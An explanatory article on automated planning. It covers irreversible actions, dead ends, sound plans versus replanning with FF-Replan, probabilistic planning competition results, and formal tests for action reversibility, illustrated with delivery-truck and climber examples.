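# Irreversible actions, dead ends and the case for acting only on sound plans

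## Plans, dead ends and actions that cannot be undone

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how an agent, such as a delivery robot, a spacecraft or an online shopping program, can choose a course of action before it acts. The agent uses a description of its actions to work out which sequence would achieve its goal, then carries out that sequence. Such descriptions are laborious to write and easy to get wrong, as Aineto and Scala (2024) observe in *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*. An agent with a faulty description can act anyway, see what goes wrong and make a new plan, or it can wait until it has a plan that is certain to work.

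Acting first is the more common choice, and a good one as long as the agent can repair its mistakes. That depends on whether it can undo its actions and whether it can still reach the goal. These two properties are related and easy to confuse, but many irreversible actions do no damage.

### A truck, a package and three places

*Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (Stern and Juba, 2017) uses a delivery problem small enough to write out in full. It has one truck, one package and three places, A, B and C. A state is a complete description of this world at one moment. The truck can be at any of the three places, and the package can be at any of them or on the truck, so there are twelve states. A goal is a condition on states. For example, "the package is at C" holds in three of the twelve, one for each place the truck could be.

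The agent can drive from any place to any other, pick the package up, and unload it. An action model describes when each action is possible (its preconditions) and what it changes (its effects). The preconditions for picking up the package at B are that the truck and the package are both there, and the only effect is that the package is now on the truck. Whatever the effects leave out stays as it was. This convention goes back to *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), which describes a planned problem-solving program for steering a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Each action in STRIPS has a list of statements to add to the description of the world and a list to delete, and all other statements still hold. An earlier system needed explicit axioms for what does not change, such as that objects stay put when the robot moves.

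A plan is a sequence of actions that ends in a state satisfying the goal, where each action's preconditions hold when it is taken. If the truck starts at A and must deliver the package from B to C, one plan is to drive to B, load the package, drive to C and unload it.

A fixed list like this is enough when every action has a single outcome. But if the truck's gripper misses the package in one attempt out of ten and leaves it on the ground, the four-step plan fails one time in ten. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state the agent may meet. It does better here because it can include the instruction to pick up the package whenever the truck and package are both at B. The agent then tries until the package is aboard, which takes 1.11 attempts on average.

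A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model for problems of this sort. It gives the probability of each possible next state for every current state and action, regardless of how that state was reached. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) defines *P\**(*s*) as the highest probability of reaching the goal from state *s* under any policy. If a gripper only misses now and then, *P\** is 1 in every state.

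### Sound plans and complete planners

A plan is sound if it is certain to reach the goal in the real world, given stated assumptions about what the agent knows. Planning researchers also apply the word to algorithms. An algorithm is sound if every plan it returns achieves the goal, and complete if it returns a plan whenever a successful one exists. *Partial-Order Planning with Concurrent Interacting Actions* (2011) gives both definitions. A planner that solves sixty out of a hundred solvable deliveries and returns no plan for the rest can be sound, but it is not complete.

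Soundness in this sense is relative to the action model, which may not match the world. Young and Moore point out in *DPOCL*, a paper on planning what to say in a conversation, that a sound algorithm does not guarantee that its plans succeed. If the model wrongly describes the gripper as perfect, the package can still fall even though the algorithm made no error.

Aineto and Scala define a transition as a state, an action and the resulting state, and call a model sound when every transition in it is also a transition of the real system. A sound algorithm returns a plan that works in the model. If the model is also sound, every step of that plan is a transition of the real system, so the plan works there too. Stern and Juba call a sound model safe, and their method learns a safe action model from records of earlier, successful plans.

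Soundness alone is easy to achieve and of little use without some measure of completeness. Aineto and Scala mention the model in which every action requires every fact and also its opposite. No action is ever possible under this model, so it contains no false transitions, but an agent that relied on it would never deliver a package. Among sound models, the better one keeps more of the real transitions.

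Aineto and Scala also define a complete model, which contains every real transition and possibly some that do not exist, so its plans may fail. But if an exhaustive search of a complete model finds no plan, the task is impossible, whereas the same result from a sound model may only mean that the agent has not learned enough yet.

### Irreversible is not the same as hopeless

In *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021) call an action reversible when other actions can restore the state before it. A sequence that does so is a reverse plan, and an action with no reverse plan is irreversible. In the three-place world every action is reversible, since the truck can drive back and unloading puts the package where it was.

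The standard for reversibility is strict, because a state includes everything the model describes. *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works* (Hoffmann, 2011) analyses a test problem called Mystery, in which trucks use fuel that nobody can replace. Every drive is irreversible, because even if the truck returns to the same place, it has less fuel than before. Whether an action is reversible can also depend on the starting state, so Faber and colleagues define reversibility relative to a set of states. For example, someone who locks a door can unlock it again if they have the key with them, but not if they left it inside.

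A dead end is a state from which the goal cannot be reached. In an MDP, such a state has *P\**(*s*) = 0, which means no policy has any chance of reaching the goal from it. *What Matters in Hierarchical Search for Combinatorial Reasoning Problems?* (2024) illustrates this with Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can never pull them. A box in a corner can never move again, so the puzzle is lost unless that corner is a marked square. Pushing the box there is irreversible in both cases, but whether it creates a dead end depends on the goal.

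Four states are enough to show the difference between the two ideas. A truck carrying the package is at a junction. One road leads to the customer's house, and another leads into a walled industrial estate with two yards. Both roads are one-way. The truck can go back and forth between the yards but cannot leave the estate. The table lists every possible step and the value of the resulting state under two different goals.

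| Step | Can the truck return? | If the goal is the house | If the goal is yard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction to house | No | Goal reached | Dead end |
| Junction to yard 1 | No | Dead end | Goal within reach |
| Yard 1 to yard 2 | Yes | Dead end | Goal reached |
| Yard 2 to yard 1 | Yes | Dead end | Goal within reach |

The column on returning does not depend on the goal, but which places are dead ends does. If the goal is the house, both yards are dead ends, even though every step between them is reversible. The drive to the house is irreversible but necessary, so an agent that refused all irreversible actions would stay at the junction forever.

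Other irreversible actions are harmless. Hoffmann calls a problem harmless if some of its actions cannot be undone but no state is a dead end. *On Reasonable and Forced Goal Orderings* (2011) gives an example from a test problem about changing wheels, in which the agent can inflate a tyre but cannot deflate it. Nothing else in the problem requires a flat tyre, so it doesn't matter that inflating one is permanent.

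Chance complicates the definition a little. Suppose the gripper succeeds in 89 attempts out of 100, misses in 10, and drops the package into a canal in 1. The best the agent can do is keep trying, which succeeds with probability 0.89 / (0.89 + 0.01), or about 98.9%. Kolobov and colleagues describe the remaining 1.1% as the smallest probability, under any policy, of running into a dead end. By their definition, the state beside the package is not itself a dead end, because the chance of success is well above zero. *Learning Generalized Policies for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning Domains* (2024), which treats actions that have several outcomes but no known probabilities, classifies a state as a dead end if the problem that starts there has no solution. If a solution has to guarantee arrival, the truck beside the package is already in a dead end. Kolobov and colleagues' definition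 is closer to the ordinary meaning of "dead end", and it distinguishes a small risk from certain failure.

### Why only irreversible steps lead into dead ends

Any step from a solvable state into a dead end must be irreversible. Suppose the goal is reachable from a state *s* and the agent steps to *s′*. If some sequence of actions leads from *s′* back to *s*, the agent can return and follow the original plan from there, so *s′* is not a dead end.

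*On Reasonable and Forced Goal Orderings* proves that a solvable problem has no dead ends if the agent can undo every sequence of actions. The agent can then return to the start from any point and carry out the solution.

Where outcomes are certain, it also follows that a run that starts in a solvable state and ends in a dead end goes wrong at one identifiable step. Every state reachable from a dead end is itself a dead end, because if one were solvable, the first dead end would have a route to the goal through it. The run therefore passes from solvable states to dead ends exactly once, and that step is irreversible. The agent may not notice when it takes that step. Hoffmann calls a dead end unrecognized when the planner's estimate of the remaining distance is still finite there. For example, a truck in the walled estate may seem well placed because it is only a hundred metres from the customer's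 house.

When outcomes depend on chance, a weaker version of the proof still holds. If the agent can get back from *s′* to *s* with probability *q*, and can reach the goal from *s* with probability *p*, then it can reach the goal from *s′* with probability at least *q* × *p*. Even an unreliable way back therefore keeps *s′* from being a dead end, though *s′* may be much worse than *s*. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) builds on an existing distinction between weak reversibility, where each outcome has some route back that may succeed, and strong reversibility, where a policy ensures the return.

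Canonaco and colleagues also consider the cost of undoing an action. Their example is a shopping agent that can put an item in the cart and take it out again for one unit of cost. If the agent has placed the order but the item has not shipped, getting back to having the item in the cart costs 3 units, for cancelling, searching and adding it again. If the item has shipped, this costs 12 units, including 10 for the return. The item may also become unavailable while the agent is adding it, so that the agent has to search again. This can happen any number of times, so the cost of undoing the order has no upper limit, even though the order is reversible in the sense the proof requires. The researchers suggest that an agent should ask a human before any action without an acceptable bound on the cost of undoing it.

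### Replanning, or waiting for a sound plan

Replanning means executing a plan that may fail and making a new one from whatever state results. FF-Replan, a planner for problems with uncertain outcomes, works this way. Replanning can work with a poor action model, and the agent can use each failure to correct the model. But it requires recoverability, which means that the goal must still be reachable after any mistake the agent may make. Recoverability is a weaker condition than reversibility. A truck that takes the wrong one-way road cannot turn back, but it loses only time if that road also leads to the customer. Recoverability is also weaker than ergodicity, the property that every state can eventually be reached from every other under some policy. Some methods for safe exploration impose ergodicity as a constraint.

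The alternative is to act only on sound plans. Stern and Juba consider settings where a failed action would have serious consequences, or where the agent is too simple to make a second plan, such as tiny robots that deliver a drug inside a human body. Such an agent cannot experiment, because an experiment might fail. It has to learn from records of what has worked before, and it will turn down some tasks it could have done.

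The better strategy depends on how much harm a failure does compared with the good a success does. The truck beside the canal has no sound plan, so a strict agent refuses the job, while a replanning agent delivers about 89 packages for each one it loses in the canal. If refusing does no harm, replanning is better unless a lost package does more than about 89 times as much harm as a delivery does good. In an example from Kolobov and colleagues, someone who misses a concert after choosing a cheap flight with a tight connection loses the price of a ticket, and can weigh that against the fare. In their other example, climbers on Everest face a loss that no finite penalty can represent, so it makes sense to maximize the chance of success first and consider cost afterwards.

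An agent can also switch between the strategies from one action to the next. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) proposes such a rule for a repair robot on the Moon. The robot may take a reversible action as long as it does not know any precondition to be false, and an irreversible one only after it has verified every precondition. It can reach for a spare part without checking that the slot is full, since a mistake wastes only a few seconds, but it must check that a unit is powered off before pulling out a module, since a mistake destroys hardware. The rule requires actions to be correctly classified as reversible or irreversible before the robot starts work, and if the robot's action model contains mistakes, this classification may be wrong too.

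## Why replanning depends on being able to recover

Acting, checking the result and planning again is almost as old as automated planning. The STRIPS program made plans for Shakey, a robot that pushed boxes from room to room and whose wheels could slip. In 1972 Richard Fikes, Peter Hart and Nils Nilsson described PLANEX, a companion program that carried out the plans and kept comparing the state of the world with what the plan required. Planning researchers call this comparison execution monitoring.

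For each step of a plan, PLANEX had a list of the facts that must hold for the rest of the plan to work. In the three-place delivery problem, the plan is to drive to B, load the package, drive to C and unload it. Before the last step, the package has to be on the truck and the truck at C. Before the drive to C, the package only has to be on the truck. Before loading, the truck and the package have to be at B, and before the first step, the package has to be at B.

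PLANEX looked for the latest step whose facts all held, and took it. If the gripper missed, that was still the loading step, so the robot repeated it. If someone had already put the package on the truck, PLANEX skipped to the drive. If the package had ended up on the ground at A, no list matched, and STRIPS had to make a new plan. The lists left out facts the plan did not depend on, so changes in those facts did not interrupt it.

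All of this helps only if a new plan exists.

### How FF-Replan works

STRIPS planned as if every action had one outcome and left PLANEX to handle unexpected results. FF-Replan takes the same approach to problems where the probabilities of outcomes are known. Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007) gave the first technical description of FF-Replan, which had won the first international probabilistic planning competition in 2004. They found its success surprising and hoped their analysis would help others beat it.

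The program first removes chance from the problem, which is called determinization. The truck beside the canal usually picks up its package, but it may miss or drop the package into the water. Single-outcome determinization keeps one result for each action. The version that won in 2004 kept the most likely one, so in its model picking up the package always works. All-outcomes determinization turns each possible result into a separate action. The planner can then choose between "pick up and succeed", "pick up and miss" and "pick up and drop in the canal", even though a real truck can't choose which of these happens.

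FF-Replan hands the simplified problem to FF, Jörg Hoffmann and Bernhard Nebel's fast planner for problems without chance. FF returns a list of actions. FF-Replan works out which state should follow each action, and stores every state along the way with the action planned for it. Then it takes the first action in the real problem and looks up the resulting state. If that state is stored, FF-Replan takes the action stored with it; otherwise, FF makes a new plan from there. This continues until FF-Replan reaches the goal or runs out of time.

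FF plans without the probabilities. Under single-outcome determinization, its model also leaves out the possibility that the package falls into the canal. All-outcomes determinization includes that possibility, but FF can select "pick up and succeed" instead and get the package in the same number of steps.

The all-outcomes version guarantees only that each action it takes begins some sequence with a non-zero chance of reaching the goal. When it enters a dead end, it finds no plan and stops, but by then the package is already in the canal.

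### What a failure costs

Suppose a plan has 20 steps and each attempt at a step fails with probability 5%, independently of the others. If a failure changes nothing and the agent can try again, each step takes 1/0.95 attempts on average, so the whole plan takes 20/0.95, or about 21, which is about one more than if nothing failed. If any failure is fatal, the agent has to succeed 20 times in a row. The probability of that is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the agent fails to finish the plan nearly two times out of three.

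Longer plans widen the gap. With 100 steps the repairable version takes about 105 attempts, and the fatal version succeeds 0.6% of the time.

A large setback can still be much better than a fatal one. If each failure sends the agent back to the start of the 20-step plan, it always reaches the goal eventually, and it needs about 36 step attempts on average ((0.95^−20 − 1)/0.05). That average rises steeply as plans get longer, reaching about 3,400 for a 100-step plan.

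Even a small share of fatal failures also does damage. If nine failures out of ten are repairable and the tenth is fatal, each step of the 20-step plan eventually succeeds with probability 0.95/(0.95 + 0.005), and the whole plan with probability 90%. An agent whose first dozen failures were all repairable might reasonably conclude that every failure is, but it would still fail in one run out of ten.

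Replanning can be guaranteed to reach the goal eventually if the agent can always recover. If there are finitely many states and the goal remains reachable from every state the agent can get into, a planner that uses all-outcomes determinization, and searches exhaustively when it has to, always finds a plan. If the longest plan it ever makes has *L* steps, and the least likely outcome on which any plan relies has probability ε, then each plan runs to the goal without a surprise with probability at least ε^*L*. The chance that *m* plans in a row fail is therefore at most (1 − ε^*L*)^*m*, which shrinks towards zero as *m* grows. The agent may take a very long time, but it reaches the goal with probability 1.

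The argument holds only if the agent makes a fresh plan after every surprise. FF-Replan reuses stored steps from older plans, which can trap it in a loop, and Yoon and colleagues suggest improving it by breaking out of such loops. The argument also holds only if the planner considers every outcome of each action. If the agent can succeed only through an unlikely outcome, single-outcome determinization may produce a problem with no solution, even though the goal is actually reachable.

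The proof fails if the agent might enter even one dead end. The usual mathematical model in this field, the stochastic shortest path problem, rules out dead ends by definition. It is a Markov decision process in which the agent tries to minimize the expected cost of reaching a goal. Pineda and Zilberstein (2017) note in *Generalizing the Role of Determinization in Probabilistic Planning* that the model is well defined only if some policy reaches the goal from every state with probability 1. Much of the theory therefore assumes recoverability.

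An agent can also lose the ability to recover because time runs out. *Probabilistic Temporal Planning*, a tutorial by Mausam, Smith and Thiébaux, lists lost opportunities and dead ends among the problems of replanning, along with safety and the computing power it needs. Its example is a robotic rover. If the rover has to take a measurement before a certain hour, a wheel slip that seems harmless in the morning may make the goal unreachable by the afternoon. The alternatives have drawbacks too, according to the tutorial, because conservative plans are wasteful and plans with a branch for every contingency are very difficult to make.

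### What happened in the competitions

The 2004 competition included two versions of a driving problem that come close to a controlled test of whether replanning depends on being able to recover. In both, the driver can take either of two routes, only one of which has spare tyres along the way. Every drive carries a small chance of a flat tyre. In one version the driver can call a breakdown service, at a penalty. In the other there is no such service, so a flat tyre with no spare at hand is a dead end.

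Each planner had 30 trials per problem, against a simulator that drew the outcomes at random. The all-outcomes version had not been an official entry, so Yoon and colleagues ran it on the same problems later. The table gives the number of trials in which each planner reached the goal.

| Problem | Can a failure be final? | Single-outcome FF-Replan | All-outcomes FF-Replan | Best other planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
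| Flat tyres, with a breakdown service | No | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Flat tyres, with no help | Yes | 7 | 7 | 30 |
| Exploding blocks | Yes | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Tower of Hanoi with risky double moves | Yes | 0 | 11 | 17 |
| Travel in which most attempts have no effect | No | 0 | 30 | 30 |

Both versions of FF-Replan fell from 30 successes to 7 when the breakdown service was removed. A competitor listed as C succeeded in all 30 trials of both versions of the problem, so the problem was not too hard. A safe route existed, but in the determinized problem it looked no better than the other route.

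Single-outcome determinization can fail even when nothing can go permanently wrong, as in the travel problem. Each action there has a very small chance of taking effect, and the agent has to repeat it until it does. The winning version modeled only the most likely result, which is that nothing happens, so no journey ever ended in its model and FF found no plan. The all-outcomes version succeeded every time.

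Exploding blocks is harder to interpret. The agent has to build towers out of blocks, and a block that has not yet detonated may go off when the agent puts it down, destroying whatever is underneath. A destroyed table or goal block is a dead end. The best approach is to put each live block down repeatedly on a block the goal does not need until it detonates, before building with it. These extra steps serve no purpose in a plan that ignores explosions. Even so, FF-Replan's few successes were the only ones. Yoon and colleagues write that only the all-outcomes version had any, but their table lists three for the other version. Planners that reasoned about the probabilities never solved the problem, and careful planning is not much of an alternative if the planner can't finish in time.

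Replanning won the competition despite doing so badly at dead ends. In *The First Probabilistic Track of the International Planning Competition* (2005), the organizers, Younes, Littman and colleagues, attribute the win to their selection of problems. They had designed some to defeat planners that ignore uncertainty, but a disproportionate number were ordinary planning problems with some noise added. Of the 20 problems in Yoon and colleagues' table, 14 are about stacking blocks or delivering boxes, where recovering from a slip takes a few extra actions at most. The all-outcomes version succeeded in every trial of all 14.

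The best evidence on the other side comes from the problems used in the 2006 competition. Bonet and Givan (2006), who ran it, report that it had four teams and nine groups of problems. FF-Replan did not take part, but Yoon and colleagues tested it on the same problems afterwards. Its all-outcomes version had the highest success rate in five of the nine groups and the second highest in the other four. Three of those five groups had dead ends. In a new exploding-blocks problem, it reached the goal in 52% of trials, against 43% for the best official entrant. In Drive, where waiting at a red light or driving along a road is occasionally fatal, the figures were 71% and 56%. In Pitchcatch, a ball-catching game where some of the preparations are likely to kill the player, they were 54% and 23%.

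Yoon and colleagues think FF-Replan did well mainly because it was fast. In Drive, two of the four official entrants never reached the goal, and in Pitchcatch three never did. A fast planner can ignore risks and still beat a careful one that produces nothing. Yoon and colleagues also found that some of the problems were easier than they had seemed. In the new version of exploding blocks, destroying the table no longer meant immediate failure. Many of the new tyre problems did not require a careful choice of route, and in some that did, FF-Replan happened to get no flat tyres. Even when FF-Replan succeeded, it could be slow. Its successful trials of Pitchcatch took 588 actions on average, compared with 20 for the official winner, a planner called FPG.

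These results justify replanning when the alternative is no plan at all, or when only the average over many trials matters. But in a competition, the organizers reset the world before every trial, restoring destroyed blocks and dead drivers, which the agent could not do itself. A planner that reaches the goal in 71% of trials may well deserve to win a competition, but few people would accept that success rate from a planner driving their car.

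### When ignoring the odds does harm

Little and Thiébaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, tried to define the problems in which determinization loses something important. They call these problems probabilistically interesting. The blog post *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* gives an informal account of their three conditions.

One planner can do better than another only if there is more than one path from the start to the goal, since otherwise any planner that finds a path does equally well. The agent's choice of action must also affect which path it follows, because better planning cannot help if luck alone decides. Finally, there must be a dead end that the agent can avoid, but not trivially. This means that at some state on the way to the goal, one action carries a higher risk of the dead end than another, and both leave some chance of success. An action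 that never leads to the goal does not count, because no planner would include it in a plan.

The truck beside the canal does not meet the last condition. It has only one way to pick up the package, so every planner that attempts the job runs the same 1.1% risk of losing the package, and FF-Replan does as well as the best of them. If the truck also carries a net and can take one extra step to hang it over the water, the risk becomes avoidable and the problem becomes interesting. FF-Replan will normally not use the net, because the plan without it is shorter.

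Little and Thiébaux's climber example is just as small. Someone is stuck on a roof after their ladder has fallen. If they call for help, somebody will certainly put the ladder back, and they can climb down it. They can also climb down without it, with a 40% chance of a fatal fall. The table shows three ways of determinizing the problem, each followed by a search for the lowest-cost plan.

| Determinization | Cost of climbing down alone | Cost of calling, then using the ladder | Cheapest plan | Chance of survival |
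|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely outcome only, each action costs 1 | 1 | 2 | Climb alone | 60% |
| All outcomes, each costs 1 | 1 | 2 | Climb alone | 60% |
| All outcomes, each costs −ln(probability) | 0.51 | 0 | Call for help | 100% |

The model in the first row omits the fall because a safe descent is the more likely result. The model in the second row includes the fall as a separate action, which the planner does not select. In both cases, the planner chooses the climb because it saves one step.

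The third row uses logarithms so that adding costs amounts to multiplying probabilities. A safe descent without the ladder has a cost of −ln 0.6, or about 0.51, and a certain outcome has a cost of 0. The lowest-cost plan is therefore the single sequence of events with the highest probability. A determinization gives the best possible answer here, so the blog post's general claim that a planner which determinizes an interesting problem will do worse than a probabilistic one is too strong.

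This method fails, though, if people in the street hear the call only half the time and the person on the roof can call again as often as they like. Calling is still the right choice, since it takes two calls on average and then leads to a certain rescue. But a successful call now has a cost of −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, compared with 0.51 for the climb, so the planner recommends the climb. The logarithm takes account of the probability of failure but not of whether the person can recover, so the risk of an unheard call adds as much to the cost as an equal risk of a fatal fall.

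### Repairs to replanning

FF-Replan needs only a list of each action's possible outcomes. Most proposals for improving it also need the probability of each outcome, which is hard for an agent to provide when its action model may be wrong.

In the paper that introduced FF-Replan, Yoon and colleagues suggest two improvements, one of which is hindsight optimization. The planner draws random numbers that fix in advance how every action would turn out at every moment. It then solves the resulting problem, which no longer involves chance, and records the first action of the plan. It repeats this many times with new random numbers, then takes the action it recorded most often. Because the outcomes are fixed before planning starts, FF can't choose lucky ones, which it can do with all-outcomes determinization.

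Taken literally, this vote would still choose the descent without the ladder, which can kill the climber. That descent succeeds in about 60 of 100 imagined futures, and it gets the vote in each of those because it is the shorter plan. A better method is to score each action separately by the share of futures in which the goal can still be reached afterwards. Calling for help then scores 100% and climbing down about 60%. FF-Hindsight, a later planner, is closer to this method because it combines the costs of the plans from all the sampled futures into an estimate for the real problem.

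Scoring can also overrate an option, because the planner solves each imagined future with full information about what is about to happen. Suppose the person on the roof could also drop to a ledge, out of earshot of the street, from which two drainpipes lead down. Only one will hold, and nothing shows which. The planner picks the right pipe in every sampled future, so the ledge scores 100, although the real chance of survival is 50%. The method also takes a lot of computation, since it has to solve many planning problems for each state the agent meets.

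The other suggestion is policy rollout. The planner simulates each available action, lets FF-Replan continue from the simulated result until it reaches the goal or a time limit, and averages the results of many runs. For the climber, about 40 of 100 simulated descents end in a fall, and every simulated call ends in a rescue. Yoon and colleagues tried a prototype on the 2006 exploding blocks and report a significant improvement over plain FF-Replan. Because FF-Replan makes the later decisions in each run, an action that is safe only if the agent is careful afterwards may look more dangerous than it is.

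Pineda and Zilberstein choose the determinization to suit the problem. They discuss triangle tireworld, in which a car crosses a triangular road map and may get a flat tyre after any move. Only some places have spares, and only one path has them all the way along. If the planner assumes that no tyre ever goes flat, it can take any path. If it assumes that a tyre goes flat after every move, the only plan left is to take the safe path, which is the best policy for the real problem on maps of any size. A planner can therefore test determinizations on small maps, which takes less computation, and then apply the one that works to large maps.

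Pessimism of this kind would also save the climber, since a planner that expects every unaided descent to end in a fall will call for help. But a planner that expects every package to fall into the canal will find no plan for the delivery, even though the truck succeeds nearly 99% of the time. A person or a learning procedure has to find out which failures are worth planning for, and Pineda and Zilberstein (2019) concede in *Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models* that the right choice is not always clear or intuitive.

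In that later work, they let the planner consider a limited number of failures. They divide each action's outcomes into primary ones, which can occur any number of times, and exceptions, which can occur at most *k* times in a run. A counter in the state tracks how many exceptions are left. With one primary outcome per action and *k* = 0, this is the method that won in 2004. With *k* = 1, a planner for the climber has to consider one fall, so it calls for help.

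In the 20-step plan, if failures are repairable and each attempt fails with probability 5%, the agent finishes without any failure 36% of the time, with at most one 72% of the time, and with at most two 91% of the time. A plan that covers two exceptions will therefore usually be enough, and the agent replans when it is not. Planning takes longer as *k* grows, because the planner has more states to consider. A higher *k* usually helps, but Pineda and Zilberstein (2017) note that one can construct cases where it leads to a worse plan. They also acknowledge that, as with virtually all replanning algorithms, they can guarantee little about the quality of the plans.

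Other planners try to limit how often anything unexpected happens. RFF, which won the 2008 competition, starts with a plan like FF-Replan's and repeatedly adds plans for states that the agent might reach but has no action for, until the probability of ending up in a state without a plan is below a chosen threshold. HMDPP, also from 2008, changes the determinized problem so that the planner favours plans from which the agent is unlikely to stray, and adds an estimate that helps it avoid dead ends. A policy can meet either aim without being the safest one available. Schmalz points out in *Probabilistic Replanning with Guarantees* that RFF cannot guarantee the highest possible probability of reaching the goal.

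Schmalz's planner, CoGNeRe, is meant to provide that kind of guarantee while still using plans from the all-outcomes determinization. It treats a policy as a flow of probability that starts at the initial state with size 1 and divides among several plans. The flow has to divide in the same proportions as the real outcomes, so if the climber's policy sends 0.6 through "climb down and survive", it also has to send 0.4 through "climb down and fall", which never reaches the goal. If the whole flow has to reach the goal, the only solution is to call for help.

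There are too many plans to consider them all, so CoGNeRe starts with a few. It finds the best way to combine them, then searches for one more plan that would lower the cost, and repeats this until no such plan exists and the policy is optimal. If it has to stop early, it can give a limit on how much better the best policy could be. Schmalz also suggests stopping as soon as the probability of reaching the goal exceeds a chosen value, such as 0.9.

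The guarantee slows CoGNeRe down: in preliminary tests it usually took longer than RFF to produce its first useful policy, although it soon produced better ones, and Schmalz expects it to converge more slowly than the leading optimal planners. For now, it also works only on problems in which no state ever recurs, for example because every action uses up fuel or time. This excludes the simplest kind of recovery, in which a gripper misses, nothing changes, and the truck tries again. CoGNeRe can handle such a problem only if the state includes something that runs out, such as the number of attempts remaining.

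## How to tell that an action is irreversible or a state is a dead end

Replanning is safe wherever the agent can recover, so an agent that knew which actions it could undo and which states were dead ends could replan freely most of the time and take care only where necessary. In principle, an ordinary planner can check both. To check whether the agent can undo an action, the planner looks for a plan from the state after the action back to the state before it. To check whether a state is a dead end, it looks for a plan from that state to the goal.

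This works for one action in one state. But suppose the truck serves three places and has ten packages to deliver, each at one of the places or on the truck. There are 3 × 4^10 states, or about 3.1 million, and the truck can drive from A to B in a third of them. Classifying that one drive would take over a million searches. Researchers have therefore looked for tests that cover many states at once. Most of these tests are fast but often inconclusive.

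Reversibility does not depend on the goal, so an agent can test its actions before it has a task. This matters most when each task starts in the state where the previous one ended. Faber and colleagues point out that dead ends are even more likely in such networks of tasks. An agent that has taken only reversible actions can still do everything it could do at the start, whatever the next task is.

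### Actions that a single action undoes

The simplest tests compare the lists of facts in the action model. Here are two actions from the delivery problem in STRIPS form.

| Action | Requires | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load the package at B | Truck at B, package at B | Package on truck | Package at B |
| Unload the package at B | Truck at B, package on truck | Package at B | Package on truck |

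Hoffmann calls an action invertible if it meets three conditions. Every fact it adds must be false beforehand, every fact it deletes must be one of its preconditions, and another action, possible immediately afterwards, must add back exactly the deleted facts and delete exactly the added ones. Loading a package onto a truck at B meets all three, because the package cannot be at B and on the truck at once, loading deletes only "package at B", which it also requires, and unloading reverses both changes.

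If every action is invertible, meaning that a single action can undo it, a solvable problem has no dead ends. A person can often establish invertibility by reading the action descriptions. This may be harder for a program, because it has to know which facts can never be true together, and Hoffmann notes that this can't be computed efficiently in general.

An agent often doesn't need to return to exactly the state it left. Suppose each drive also marks the destination as visited, and nothing ever removes a mark. After driving from A to B and back, the truck is where it started, but both places are now marked. Hoffmann calls such a drive "at least invertible", because another action restores every fact it deleted and removes nothing that was true before the drive. In basic STRIPS, preconditions and goals only require certain facts to be true, so any plan that worked before the trip still works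 with the extra marks. If some action required B to be unvisited, a planner such as FF would store "B is unvisited" as a separate fact. The drive to B would delete that fact and the return trip would not restore it, so the drive would not be at least invertible.

Inflating a tyre also fails this test, but it is harmless because no action removes what it adds, and neither the goal nor any other action needs what it deletes. Hoffmann proves that a solvable problem has no dead ends if every action is either at least invertible or harmless in this way. The proof shows how to reach the goal from any state. The agent goes back through its past actions in reverse order, undoing those that have an inverse and noting the others. This returns it to the start, except that some tyres are already inflated. It then follows the original solution, skipping the inflating it has already done.

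An action that fails these tests may still be reversible. On a circuit of one-way roads from A to B to C and back to A, no single action undoes the drive from A to B, but driving on to C and then to A does. An action can also fail because of how the model is written. In one of Hoffmann's examples, an action deletes a fact that is not among its preconditions but is always true when the action is possible. The agent may be able to undo the action every time, but comparing the lists does not reveal this.

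### One undo plan for every state

For the one-way circuit, the test has to search for a longer reverse plan. In *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning*, Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2020) proposed uniform reversibility, which means that the same reverse plan works whatever state the agent took the action in. An action is universally reversible if the agent can undo it in every state where the action is possible. The drive from A to B has both properties, because driving on to C and then to A undoes it wherever the packages are.

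Chrpa, Faber and Morak (2021), in *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility*, found a shortcut for actions of this kind, which change only things their preconditions mention. They prove that if one reverse plan works in every state, it involves only the things in those preconditions. If a step required an open barrier, the plan would fail wherever the barrier was closed. If a step closed the barrier, it would stay closed even where it had been open at the start. The planner can therefore ignore the barrier and all ten packages, and search three truck positions instead of 3.1 million states.

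A similar simplification can prove that an action is irreversible. The planner keeps all the actions but removes everything from their descriptions except the truck's position. Removing conditions can only make more actions possible, so if the truck still has no way back to A, it has none in the full problem, and the agent can never undo the drive.

Some actions fall between the two tests because they may be reversible only in some states. Suppose each place has room for one truck, so a truck can drive only to a free place. The agent can undo a drive from A to B by returning through C if C is free, but perhaps not otherwise. Chrpa and colleagues handle this by testing a copy of the action that has "C is free" as an extra precondition. The copy passes, so the agent knows one condition under which it can undo the drive. They also give an algorithm that builds up such a condition while searching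 for the reverse plan.

Requiring a fixed reverse plan is strict, since an agent can usually look at its situation before deciding how to get back. In *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning*, Daum, Torralba and colleagues ask whether the agent can always undo an action, even if it needs different steps in different states. They translate the question into contingent planning, which produces plans that branch on what the agent observes. They also test whether the agent can always reach a state at least as good as the original, which extends Hoffmann's weaker kind of inverse to longer plans. However, contingent planning is computationally much harder in the worst case than the search over truck positions.

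### Actions with several outcomes

When outcomes are uncertain, both an action and the attempt to undo it can go wrong. In *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions*, Med, Chrpa and colleagues give the example of a room with a door and a window. Airing the room opens both, but closing the window may break it, and a broken window can't be repaired. Airing is weakly reversible because the agent has some chance of restoring the room, but it is not strongly reversible because success isn't guaranteed.

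In another version of the example, the window can break only if the agent closes it while the door is open. If both were closed before the agent aired the room, it can undo this by shutting the door first, trying again whenever the door fails to close, and then shutting the window. Airing the room is therefore strongly reversible from that starting state. This assumes that the door will eventually close if the agent keeps trying, an assumption planning researchers call fairness.

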